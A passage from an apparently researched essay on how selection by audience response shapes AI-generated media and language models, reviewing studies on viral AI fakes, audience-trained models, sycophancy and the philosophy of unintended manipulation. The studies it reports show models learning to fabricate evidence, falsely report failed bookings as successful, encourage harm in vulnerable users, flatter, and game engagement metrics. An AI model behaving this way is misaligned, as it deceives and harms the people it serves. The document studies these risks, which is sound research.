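More systematic evidence comes from X. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) studied more than 150,000 posts with pictures or videos that users had flagged as misleading through Community Notes, X's system of user-written fact-checks. It defined a post as viral if its combined likes, reposts and replies were in the top 1% for the month. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among the viral posts as among all the flagged posts, and AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common. Real images with false captions were slightly less common among the viral posts (0.91 times).

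This suggests that AI fakes spread more easily than older kinds of visual deception, mainly by attracting likes rather than replies. But the data include only posts that users had flagged. AI-generated posts took longer to get their first note, so users may be missing many small AI fakes and catching mostly those that have already spread. The AI fakes in the data would then be more viral than AI fakes in general. The comparison also covers only misleading posts, so it can't show whether AI fakes spread more easily than honest posts.

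### From first version to copies

One of the most popular genres of AI-generated video is the cat melodrama. Li and Banks describe a 60-second clip, viewed 186.5 million times, in which a poor ginger cat saves up for a ring but his partner leaves with a rich white cat in a luxury car. Li and Banks also analysed 516 posts and comments about AI slop from six Reddit forums, written between January 2023 and October 2025. Users had noticed recurring elements, such as cruelty to animals and black cats as villains. "Why are so many AI slop videos about animal abuse?" one asked. Another wrote, "They're making rape AI slop now", which suggests that this user thought the genre had become more extreme.

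Selection for shock could have produced such a change. However, some of these forums are for complaining about AI content, and people there tend to share the worst examples they find. Li and Banks studied how users think about slop and did not count how often cruelty appeared from month to month. The cats are also openly fictional, so cruelty to them may hold people's attention without deceiving anyone, unlike the fake amateur footage of natural disasters that Li and Banks mention as another genre.

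Researchers have traced the origins of viral content more closely on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Screenshots of agents claiming to be conscious or founding a crustacean religion spread worldwide, and many people thought nobody had planned this behaviour. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) examined when the agents posted. The software activated each agent at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggested that a person was prompting the agent.

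None of the six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four came from accounts that showed signs of human involvement, the platform's own design had suggested another, and the evidence on the last was mixed. Timing is indirect evidence, but the study gives reason not to assume that a viral theme arose without a designer. An earlier analysis that Li cites found that about a third of all messages on Moltbook duplicated viral templates, so a theme planted by a person could then spread through copies that no person had written.

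Nobody appears to have measured whether later versions of a viral genre are more manipulative than earlier ones. The Facebook captions show that creators copied appeals to pity, but not whether "No one ever blessed me" replaced something milder or appeared alongside it. A test would need dated versions of a genre, their view counts, and ratings of manipulation from people who didn't know which versions came first. It would also need versions that didn't spread, because they show what the audience rejected, and collections of viral posts leave these out.

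The test would also need to account for what generators produce without any selection. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) asked 101 people to compare ten winning stories from a fiction competition with ten written by the language model GPT-4o from the same premises. The 35 participants who understood kitsch as sentimental or emotionally manipulative writing judged the AI story kitschier in 85% of comparisons. Participants generally enjoyed the AI stories more. A creator who asks a similar model for a touching story may therefore get a heavily sentimental one on the first attempt. Training on people's ratings (RLHF) may already have favoured such writing.

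### An education channel that rewrites its own rules

*An AI Factory for Technology Education* (Hernandez, Amado-Salvatierra and Hernandez Rizzardini, 2026) describes an automated channel that produced 26 guides to AI tools between March and July 2026 with about an hour and a half of human work a week. AI agents research and write each guide, along with social media posts to promote it. A reader comments with a keyword to receive the guide, and software replies with a link.

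The selection metric is a score for each post:

score = reactions + 3 × comments + 2 × shares

Twice a week, software analyses the scores and updates a strategy file, which lists rules the generator must follow and ideas it must not try again. The system reads the file before choosing a topic and again before writing, so later content inherits from earlier content through this text file, and the model's weights never change.

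The first analysis covered 16 posts. Those with a contrarian opening averaged 817, 83% above the overall average of 447.5, and the system made that style the default. In the next analysis, of 20 posts, contrarian openings still scored highest, but their average had fallen to 387.5, 29% above an overall average that had itself fallen to 300.9. Some of the original lead was probably luck, since the system had picked the best style from a handful of posts. Hernandez and colleagues say that audience fatigue, a change in the platform's reach or different topics could explain the overall decline, but their data can't separate these causes.

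The system also stopped favouring openings that told a story about the creator by default, after these became the worst performers. The file records the change so that the generator won't return to them by accident. This could also preserve a mistake, because the second analysis included only four posts that opened with the creator's own activity, and banning such openings prevents the system from collecting more evidence about them.

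Another rule shows how a loop can raise its metric without improving much else. Posts with a keyword scored an average of 314.1, and posts without one 182.5. Only two posts had no keyword, so the comparison is weak. More importantly, keyword posts include a request to comment, and the score gives each comment three times the weight of a reaction, so the keyword would raise the score even if readers were no more interested in the guide.

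The channel's purpose is harmless, and a human operator approves the outline and the finished material and can override any rule. Every factual claim must come from an official source, so popularity can change how a post opens but is not supposed to change its facts. Hernandez and colleagues did not measure how often errors got through or whether readers learned anything. On a channel without these checks, the same loop could make a false or frightening opening the default if it worked best.

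### Spam, propaganda and entertainment

Deliberate spam explains much of the Facebook material. Of the Pages that DiResta and Goldstein studied, 50 had changed their names, often after covering a completely different subject. One had belonged to a touring band and had about 9,400 followers. In late December 2023 it became "Life Nature", began posting AI images and gained nearly 329,000 followers in a week. Some Pages sold products that didn't exist. If fake accounts also supplied likes and comments, Facebook's ranking was partly responding to bought engagement, and the audience had less influence on which images spread than it appears from the engagement counts.

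A spammer who only wants clicks can let the audience choose the theme. The spammer may post 200 pictures deliberately but discover without planning to that, say, pictures of amputees outperform pictures of sunsets. DiResta and Goldstein did not interview the operators, so they couldn't tell how much each one had planned. In The Conversation, they describe motives ranging from innocently seeking followers to fraud.

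Propaganda does not explain the Facebook images well. Their most common subjects were houses and cabins (on 43 Pages), children (28), wood carvings (19) and Jesus (13). Propaganda better explains political fakes, whose makers choose a message first and then try to spread it. Likes are also easy to buy, so paid promotion could be part of why AI fakes on X do so well.

Many people make and watch synthetic media because they enjoy it. *YouTube shares data on how creators are using AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports on a YouTube-commissioned study in which nearly two-thirds of people who post videos wanted to use AI to put themselves into their content. Fans of the 2026 football World Cup made anime clips of the players. *The 2026 World Cup, Anime Edition* (2026) reports that the players in the most clips didn't have the highest engagement per clip. Vozinha and Rayan Cherki appeared in far fewer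 clips but had some of the highest averages. These creators may have been choosing players they liked instead of copying the clips that performed best, although averages based on a few clips are unreliable.

An experiment with labels could help separate entertainment from deception. A platform could show the same post to similar groups of viewers and clearly label it as AI-generated for some of them, chosen at random. A cat melodrama should lose little engagement, because viewers already knew the cats weren't real. If a carver's post captioned "Made it with my own hands" lost most of its likes, that would suggest people had liked it because they thought the carver was real. Some viewers avoid anything with an AI label, so the experiment would have to compare how much engagement each kind of post lost.

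## Language models trained on audience response

When a developer retrains a model on what audiences chose, the audiences' choices affect everything the model writes afterwards, including what it writes for people who never took part. Meta trained AdLlama on click data, but its live test of the model did not measure deception. Other researchers have tested for deception, mostly with language models simulating the audience.

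### Three markets with a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over a simulated audience, then checked whether the models' writing had become more deceptive or harmful. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traces the name to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. He used Moloch, a god associated with child sacrifice, as a symbol of competition that leaves everyone worse off.

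The two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each have about 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In the sales task, a model wrote a pitch for an electronics product based on its Amazon description. In the election task, it wrote a short campaign speech based on a candidate's biography, and in the social media task, a post about a news article. The models were instructed to win customers, votes or likes while staying faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

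GPT-4o-mini, another language model, simulated an audience of 20 film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each source, the model being trained wrote two messages, writing out some reasoning before each. Every character commented on both messages and chose one, and the majority's choice won.

El and Zou trained on the winners in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the winning message and the reasoning before it, and training ignores the loser. Training minimises

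−log π(winner | source)

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the winning message. The second method, text feedback, also teaches the model to predict what the audience said about the two messages:

−log π(winner | source) − λ × sum of log π(comment | source, both messages)

The sum includes all 20 characters' comments, with their weight, λ, set to 1. Each model went through its training data once. Both methods therefore amount to best-of-2 selection followed by one round of inheritance.

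GPT-4o then checked the test messages for five problems. The table shows win rates as percentage points above 50%, the rate at which a trained model would beat its untrained version if training made no difference. The other rows show the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training.

| | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
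|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: win rate | +0.1 | +0.5 | +6.3 | +5.9 |
| Misrepresentation | 0.91 → 1.43 | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.41 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
| Elections: win rate | +2.4 | +3.0 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| Disinformation | 5.70 → 6.97 | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Populist language | 26.69 → 30.01 | 26.69 → 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.45 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
| Social media: win rate | +5.4 | +7.5 | +2.8 | +2.4 |
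| Disinformation | 1.66 → 3.97 | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 6.64 | 7.78 → 5.53 |
| Unsafe encouragement | 1.60 → 1.69 | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.24 | 0.98 → 1.37 |

The problems became more common in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which got more likes while containing less disinformation.

### Checking the headline figures

The paper's abstract is more dramatic than its table because, for sales and elections, it pairs gains and harms from different models or training methods. For sales, the 6.3% gain comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama after text feedback. For elections, the 4.9% gain in vote share comes from Llama after text feedback, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation and 12.5% rise in populist rhetoric come from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning. The social media figures all come from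 Qwen after text feedback. El and Zou kept the abstract's figures when the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

The abstract's pairs of figures do not show how much less honest any one model became as it gained. Matching each gain with the harm measured in the same model does not always make the harm look smaller. In the election task, Llama's 4.9-point gain came with 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populist language.

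Most of the large percentage increases also start from very low rates. The largest, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is a rise from 17 to 49 of Qwen's posts out of 1,024 (1.66% to 4.79%). A reader of Language Log mocked that figure's "spurious precision", with some justification. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is a change from about 23 pitches to about 27, and chance alone would typically shift that difference by seven. The paper's standard deviations don't measure this variation, because they come from running GPT-4o's check three times on the same messages.

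Qwen's rise from 17 posts to 49 is too large to attribute to chance. Most of the other changes could individually be chance. Nearly all of them go in the same direction, which is better evidence than any one of them alone, but the comparisons aren't independent because they share models and test sources.

"Disinformation" is also too strong a word for what the check measured. GPT-4o looked only for numbers that did not appear in the source, so it would count a true figure that the trained model happened to know and miss a lie without numbers. In El and Zou's example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model put the number at 80 in its post. A clearer case of deception comes from the sales task, where a trained model advertised a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone" although the product description did not mention silicone.

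### Did deception win the votes?

The extra problems can explain only a small part of the extra success. Qwen's share of posts with added numbers rose by 3.1 percentage points. If all the additional posts had won, instead of half of them, the win rate would have risen by only about 1.6 points, but it rose by 7.5. For Llama's sales pitches after text feedback, the same calculation explains less than 0.2 points of the 5.9-point increase. The audience must mostly have been choosing something else, perhaps vividness or concrete detail, with the false claims as a side effect.

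Picking the better of two messages can at most double a rare trait's frequency among the winners, because a winner can have the trait only if one of the two messages had it. For Qwen's added numbers, doubling gives 3.3% of posts, yet the rate reached 4.0% after rejection fine-tuning and 4.8% after text feedback. These rates exceed the limit by only 7 and 15 posts, so the excess may be chance. If it is real, the model did more than copy the invented numbers in winning posts. It may have learned to include specifics in general and made some up when the article supplied none.

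DarwinTunes included a control with random selection, but El and Zou did not train a comparable model on randomly chosen messages. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of the audience's choices from the effect of the additional training.

They also tried an audience of profiles that listed only age, sex, education, income, and city or country, instead of film characters. The models' win rates rose about as much as before, or more. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections rose again, by averages of 18.0% and 19.3%, but election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The same training procedure can therefore produce different harms when the audience changes, and the models could please this audience without some of the harms that appeared with the first.

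El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. They recruited 40 participants, kept the 38 who passed attention checks, and showed them pairs of descriptions for 49 products. Participants preferred the text-feedback model's description to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the rate in the simulation. The result is statistically significant (p = 0.00016), although the calculation treats the choices as independent when each person made about 24 of them.

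This shows that training on a simulated audience can make a model more appealing to people, but it provides almost no evidence on whether people reward deception. At the rate GPT-4o found, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have contained a misrepresentation. Participants also saw only the two descriptions, with no product information to check them against. El and Zou suggest that training on real users might do less damage, since real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication.

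### Simulated users who reward harm

El and Zou did not tell their audience to prefer dishonest messages. In an earlier experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, deliberately created users whose approval a chatbot could win by harming or deceiving them. They wanted to test whether the chatbot would discover this weakness during training.

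They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to produce more of the first and less of the second, then repeated the process with new conversations. The experiments covered four kinds of use:

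- In therapy-style conversations, users described an urge to drink, gamble, steal or be violent, and rated the chatbot highly if it supported them. It learned to encourage the urge.
- When users asked for help with a booking, the booking software always returned an error that they could not see. The chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
- Some users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead.
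- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with the user's opinion, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful, so the problem was not limited to one small model.

Not everyone seeking help for an addiction would reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy conversations with only some of the users vulnerable. Background notes implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. When just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

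The training procedure didn't instruct the model to single anyone out. Encouraging everybody would have lost the approval of the 98% of users who weren't vulnerable, and advising everybody well would have lost some of the approval available from the 2% who were. The model could therefore score highest by telling the two groups apart and encouraging only the vulnerable users. It still did this when the notes didn't say that these users were gullible, so it could identify them from other cues. On standard tests of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than before training.

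When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. They call this "motivated reasoning" caused by training. Written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so it is weak evidence of a plan to manipulate.

The experiments show how training responds to exploitable users but don't measure how common such users are. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that real booking systems don't fail every time and that risky choices don't reliably lead to happier users, but they reply that a small minority of exploitable users is enough to produce the effect. This is a fair reply for the therapy conversations, where they varied the proportion of vulnerable users, but they ran no such test in the other three settings.

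### Repeated rounds against a stubborn listener

The closest follow-up, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), measured made-up claims more directly. It used 1,221 historical trials from London's Old Bailey. A language model playing the prosecutor had three turns to persuade a second model, playing a juror, to convict. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so an auditing model could count the claims that the list didn't support.

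The prosecutor's reward was essentially the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction. Training ran for 100 steps, each with newly written arguments, so selection and inheritance continued for much longer than in El and Zou's single pass. When the juror started at a 10% probability of conviction, the average shift for the larger of the two main prosecutor models rose from 37 to 86 percentage points. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

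The models also kept the habit in tasks they weren't trained on, where they tried to interest a buyer in a house or persuade a patient to eat better. The smaller model included false information in 73% of its performances after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all of them after training against the stubborn one.

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 arguments to find out which tactics the reward favoured, adjusting for the strength of each case and the prosecutor's instructions. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and pressing the juror to change their belief were among the tactics most strongly associated with success, and logical argument was also associated with success. A reward based only on persuasion gives no extra credit for logical argument, so training can settle on whichever effective tactic the model produces first.

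The researchers then asked the prosecutor models whether their own fabricated claims were true. As training went on, the models became worse at spotting the fabrications, even though these became easier to spot. They made more errors when asked during a trial than when asked separately. Some of the fabrications therefore look like deception, because the model could identify the claim as unsupported, and others look like ordinary hallucination, because it could not.

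### Reactions from real users

Companies have also trained chatbots on real reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from Meta's AI assistant. Only about one message in 1,000 receives one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then used it alongside existing rewards for helpfulness and safety to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The model wrote four replies to each prompt, and training favoured the best one.

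They tested three versions on users, with at least a million prompts for each. Compared with the version that ignored hearts, one that gave them a small weight received 9.7% more hearts, and one with three times that weight received 28% more. The replies became noticeably more "positive and bubbly". Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions that counted hearts, and helpfulness fell further in the one that gave them more weight. Seeking hearts conflicted with safety partly because people rarely send one to a chatbot that refuses a request, even when it is right to refuse.

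Too much weight on hearts could also lead the model to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often used the heart to close a conversation warmly, and the model learned to prompt them to do so. This is mostly harmless, but it raises the metric without improving the answer. The researchers had chosen hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the assistant a week or two later. That correlation may not hold once a model starts soliciting hearts.

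OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that the company finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

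The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

User response also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the model. The small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like it, and the standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision. Nobody intended to make the model flatter users, but the testers' doubts had given the company some warning.

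The episode is strong evidence that such a model can pass through an ordinary commercial process, but weaker evidence that thumbs-up ratings caused the problem. OpenAI combined several changes, including to memory and data freshness, and the account gives no results for a version without the new reward.

### How much sycophancy comes from people's choices

Two later studies give a more mixed picture of whether people train models to flatter them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between chatbot answers. In all three, people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user more often than the one that agreed less. The difference between the two shares of comparisons was 10.6 percentage points in answers rated by paid crowdworkers, 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote,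 and 1.5 points in a dataset with annotators from five countries.

Much of this preference was reasonable, since people often liked agreement when the user was right. But when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 points among the crowdworkers. The five-country annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A developer who trains on public votes could therefore select for misplaced approval much more strongly than one who pays annotators, at least on questions where people want to hear that they behaved well.

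Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the stage of training at which sycophancy appears. They tested three openly documented models at each stage on three sycophancy benchmarks. Before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

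These models learned from fixed preference datasets, not from live user reactions like those OpenAI added. The result still matters for audience selection, because a model may flatter people before any audience has rewarded it. Earlier audiences could be part of the reason. OpenAI says the example answers it uses before reinforcement learning come from people or from existing models. If those models had learned to please users, a new one could learn to do the same from their answers, without any new ratings. Yang and colleagues did not test this possibility.

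### Persuasive answers and inaccurate ones

The largest experiment with real people is about politics. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models. In the treatment conversations, the model tried to move the participant towards a particular position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

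In one part of the study, researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This best-of-n selection by a model of the audience leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged. With two Llama models, it increased the average change in opinion by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3. It also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points.

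By contrast, fine-tuning the same models on the most persuasive earlier conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points and did not significantly change persuasion. El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning also trains a model to imitate winners, but in this case imitation made the output more accurate. Training on winners passes on their other shared traits, good or bad. The earlier conversations came from a range of models, so the Llama models may have learned from better-informed ones.

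Inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of persuasion. People responded to large amounts of apparent evidence, and models that produced more of it got more of it wrong. The most persuasive conversations contained the most checkable claims, and selecting replies with the reward model added about one claim per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, it made inaccurate claims more often but was no more persuasive. Across the whole study, inaccurate claims had no additional persuasive effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

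The effect was smaller for commercial models that already had extensive training, possibly because their 12 candidate replies were more alike. Using the reward model to choose among these replies raised persuasiveness by an average of 0.63 points.

Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025) used likes to measure audience response in *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*. They collected 2.76 million comments on videos about climate change, then fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on emotional comments from the 10% with the most likes and another on randomly chosen emotional comments. The second copy is the kind of control that El and Zou's experiment lacked.

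The researchers estimated that the model trained on popular comments would get 7.25 likes per comment and the control 2.20. Nobody posted the generated comments, and the researchers based each estimate on the likes of the real comment closest in meaning. When they used the two closest comments instead, the first model's estimate fell to 4.88 and the control's to 2.07. The estimates show that the model learned to write like popular commenters, but real likes also depend on timing, the video and who is watching.

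Dong and colleagues also trained models to express particular views. Comments that denied climate change scored 1.91 predicted likes, comments that accepted it scored 3.23, and comments from a more extreme denial model scored 2.37. With this audience, selecting for likes alone would apparently have favoured acceptance over denial. Someone who had already decided to spread denial might still get more attention with the extreme version.

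### Targets, audiences and harms compared

| Study | What the training or selection rewarded | Audience | Harm measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Winning a choice between two messages | Simulated film characters | Misrepresentation, added numbers, populism, unsafe encouragement | Small rises in most comparisons |
| Williams and colleagues | High user ratings | Simulated users, some or all exploitable | Harmful advice, lies about bookings, extreme agreement | Large rises within a few rounds |
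| Wei, Desai and colleagues | Change in belief | Simulated juror | Fabrication and coercive pressure | About one fabrication per trial to more than six |
| Han, Chen and colleagues | Hearts, helpfulness and safety | Meta AI users | Loss of helpfulness and safety | Both scores fell |
| OpenAI | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, with other rewards | ChatGPT users | No specific measure before launch | Sycophancy, then withdrawal |
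| Hackenburg and colleagues | Predicted change in opinion | UK adults | Inaccurate claims | 2.22 points fewer accurate claims |
| Dong and colleagues | Likes on past comments | Brazilian YouTube users | No direct measure of deception | Higher predicted likes |

The most severe results come from models trained for many rounds on simulated audiences. More rounds should increase harm, as the breeder's equation predicts, but the simulated audiences also differed from real ones. Williams and colleagues simulated users who rewarded harm, and the Old Bailey juror was a single model that the prosecutor could learn to exploit over 100 steps. No experiment here varied the number of rounds with a real audience, so the effect of repetition can't be separated from the effect of using simulated audiences.

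The developer's goal also matters. Hackenburg and colleagues, like Wei, Desai and colleagues, set out to change people's minds, so only the inaccuracy was unplanned. Hearts, likes and thumbs-up ratings are closer to ordinary audience selection, since people give them to express approval, whether or not their beliefs have changed. With those metrics, the harms seen with real users were misplaced warmth and agreement. This may be because selecting for approval favours them over invented facts, or because nobody checked the hearts experiment or the GPT-4o update for invented facts in the same way.

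A chatbot also has information about its reader, which the writer of a public post usually lacks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, without further training. The chatbot that singled out 2% of its users relied on similar cues. A generator that writes one advertisement for everybody depends on delivery software to find the susceptible readers.

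## Whether influence nobody intended is manipulation

Suppose a news site has an article about a routine test that found traces of lead in a city's tap water, far below the legal limit. The site's software uses a language model to write 1,000 headlines, tests them on readers and keeps the one with the most clicks, which is "City Tells Parents to Stop Giving Children Tap Water". The city has given no such advice. Nobody at the site has read the headline or wanted to frighten anyone.

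The headline is manipulative content under the working definition, since it gets its clicks by deceiving people. It is harder to say whether anyone, or anything, has manipulated the parents who believed it. Philosophers disagree about such cases, largely because they disagree about whether manipulation requires intent.

### The case for requiring an intention

The philosopher Robert Noggle argued in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) that manipulation requires intent. He described a manipulator as adjusting three "levers" in another person: belief, desire and emotion. Each has ideal settings. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should follow what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should fit the facts. A person acts manipulatively by trying to move someone away from these ideals. Iago does this to Othello with insinuations, and a man can do it to his friend without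 lying, by sulking to get his way.

People disagree about which facts are relevant and which emotions fit, so Noggle had to decide whose ideals count, and he chose the influencer's. He wanted manipulation to work like lying, where someone who asserts what she believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. He also thought people should be able to tell when they are manipulating someone, since it makes little sense to forbid something they can't know they are doing.

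Noggle accepted the odd result that a racist who sincerely tries to stir up racial fear is not manipulating anyone, though he may be doing something worse. Gillian Brock raised the case of a sincere advertiser who persuades people by non-rational means. Noggle replied that this advertiser doesn't manipulate, just as an eccentric who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat doesn't lie. By the same reasoning, nobody manipulated the parents, even though the headline misled them.

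The best reason to think manipulation requires intention is that neither the technique nor the effect seems to separate it from other influence. One person may describe starving children vividly so that you give their suffering its proper weight, and a swindler may use the same words to steal your money. A therapist and a brainwasher can both use conditioning. An out-of-date map and a doctored one can send a traveller down the same wrong road, but only the doctored map involves manipulation. If intention weren't required, every honest mistake that persuades someone might count as manipulation.

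The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), also by Noggle, describes a related argument by Massimo Renzo that a manipulator uses a person's own ability to respond to reasons for the manipulator's ends. This may explain why people feel violated when they discover they were manipulated, but merely annoyed when they find they misread a map. Software that counts clicks has no ends in that sense.

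These arguments show that manipulation requires more than misleading someone, but not that it requires an intention to mislead.

### Manipulating without meaning to

In ordinary speech, people can be called manipulative even if they have no conscious plan. In an example from Kate Manne, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman called Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks neglect her. Manne argues that the gifts are a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Young children can also seem manipulative before they are capable of the complicated intentions that some theories of manipulation require.

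Marcia Baron argues for a weaker requirement. On her view, a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do what she wants and be reckless about how she does it, and she may be unaware of that aim. In 1996 Noggle thought that a child who sulks because she sincerely believes she deserves more attention isn't manipulating. But in the encyclopedia entry, which he revised in March 2026, he calls Baron's and Manne's reasons for relaxing the requirement "compelling".

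Joan and the child still have minds and want something from other people. Their cases help us judge an editor who looks only at click rates and never asks why one headline gets more clicks than another. They help much less with software, which has no hidden wishes.

### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, replaces the intention to lead astray with carelessness. On his account, a person acts manipulatively when two conditions hold:

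- The person aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
- The person disregards whether that method reveals any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A rough test for manipulation is whether the influencer would have used the method even if it had revealed no reasons. The news site would have, because its software keeps the most-clicked headline regardless of content.

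Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, calls the view "indifference" because "careless" suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many of them scheme carefully. He also replaces the aim in the first condition with a function, so the account also covers a news site run entirely by software. YouTube's "watch next" system, for example, has the function of keeping people watching, whether or not anyone intended a particular recommendation, and it selects an extremist video without regard to whether the video gives the viewer a reason to watch.

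The account may cover too much. Suppose the winning headline had been "Lead in City Tap Water Far Below Legal Limit". The software would still have chosen it for its clicks, so the site's influence would still count as manipulative. Klenk accepts such results. He cites Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because they are the most effective way to win. He also concedes that many ordinary sales would count, and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. His position is consistent, but "manipulative" then no longer distinguishes the false headline from the accurate one, which is the difference that matters most to a parent. Klenk says that avoiding an overly broad classification of generative AI remains a key challenge.

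In his earlier paper, Klenk suggested that machines might be unable to aim at revealing reasons, since most could not grasp cause and effect. That is too broad for current language models, which can explain reasons well when asked, but it still applies to a program that counts clicks. A site could come closer to meeting Klenk's standard by testing only accurate, informative headlines, because the winner would then be chosen partly for the information it gives readers.

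### Functions without a designer

Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson do not require manipulation to be intended, but they still consider how the influence works. In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), they imagine an Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to find videos and advertisements that will interest people, as measured by viewing time and clicks. After training, the algorithm shows Americans of all political views far-right videos urging insurrection, paired with advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise with the videos, and others find them repulsive but can't look away. The engineer did not foresee this.

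An account of manipulation that doesn't require intention has to rule out chance influences. Pepp and colleagues describe Daniel, three months sober, who sees a stranger resembling the former partner he used to drink with and suddenly feels an overwhelming desire to get drunk. The stranger has bypassed Daniel's rational decision-making but hasn't manipulated him. Pepp and colleagues therefore set two conditions. A feature must tend to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and that tendency must be part of the reason the feature is there. Daniel's case fails the second condition because the effect of the stranger's face on him doesn't explain why it looks the way it does. The algorithm, however, shows insurrection videos partly because of their effect on viewers.

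The encyclopedia lists this as one of the views on which technology manipulates "in a looser sense". The Cardiff post goes further and claims that the algorithm itself is the manipulator.

Many harmless hoverflies are striped like wasps. Birds tended to avoid the more wasp-like flies, so those flies left more offspring. The stripes therefore have the function of misleading birds, although no fly planned it. In this sense, a trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait is there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. In the same sense, a false headline that survives because it deceives people has the function of deceiving them.

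A headline may win a test through luck or vivid wording, so winning doesn't prove that it has this function. If the falsehood had nothing to do with the win, the headline fails Pepp and colleagues' second condition, although it deceives readers just as much. The site could check whether the falsehood contributed by testing the headline against an equally vivid true one.

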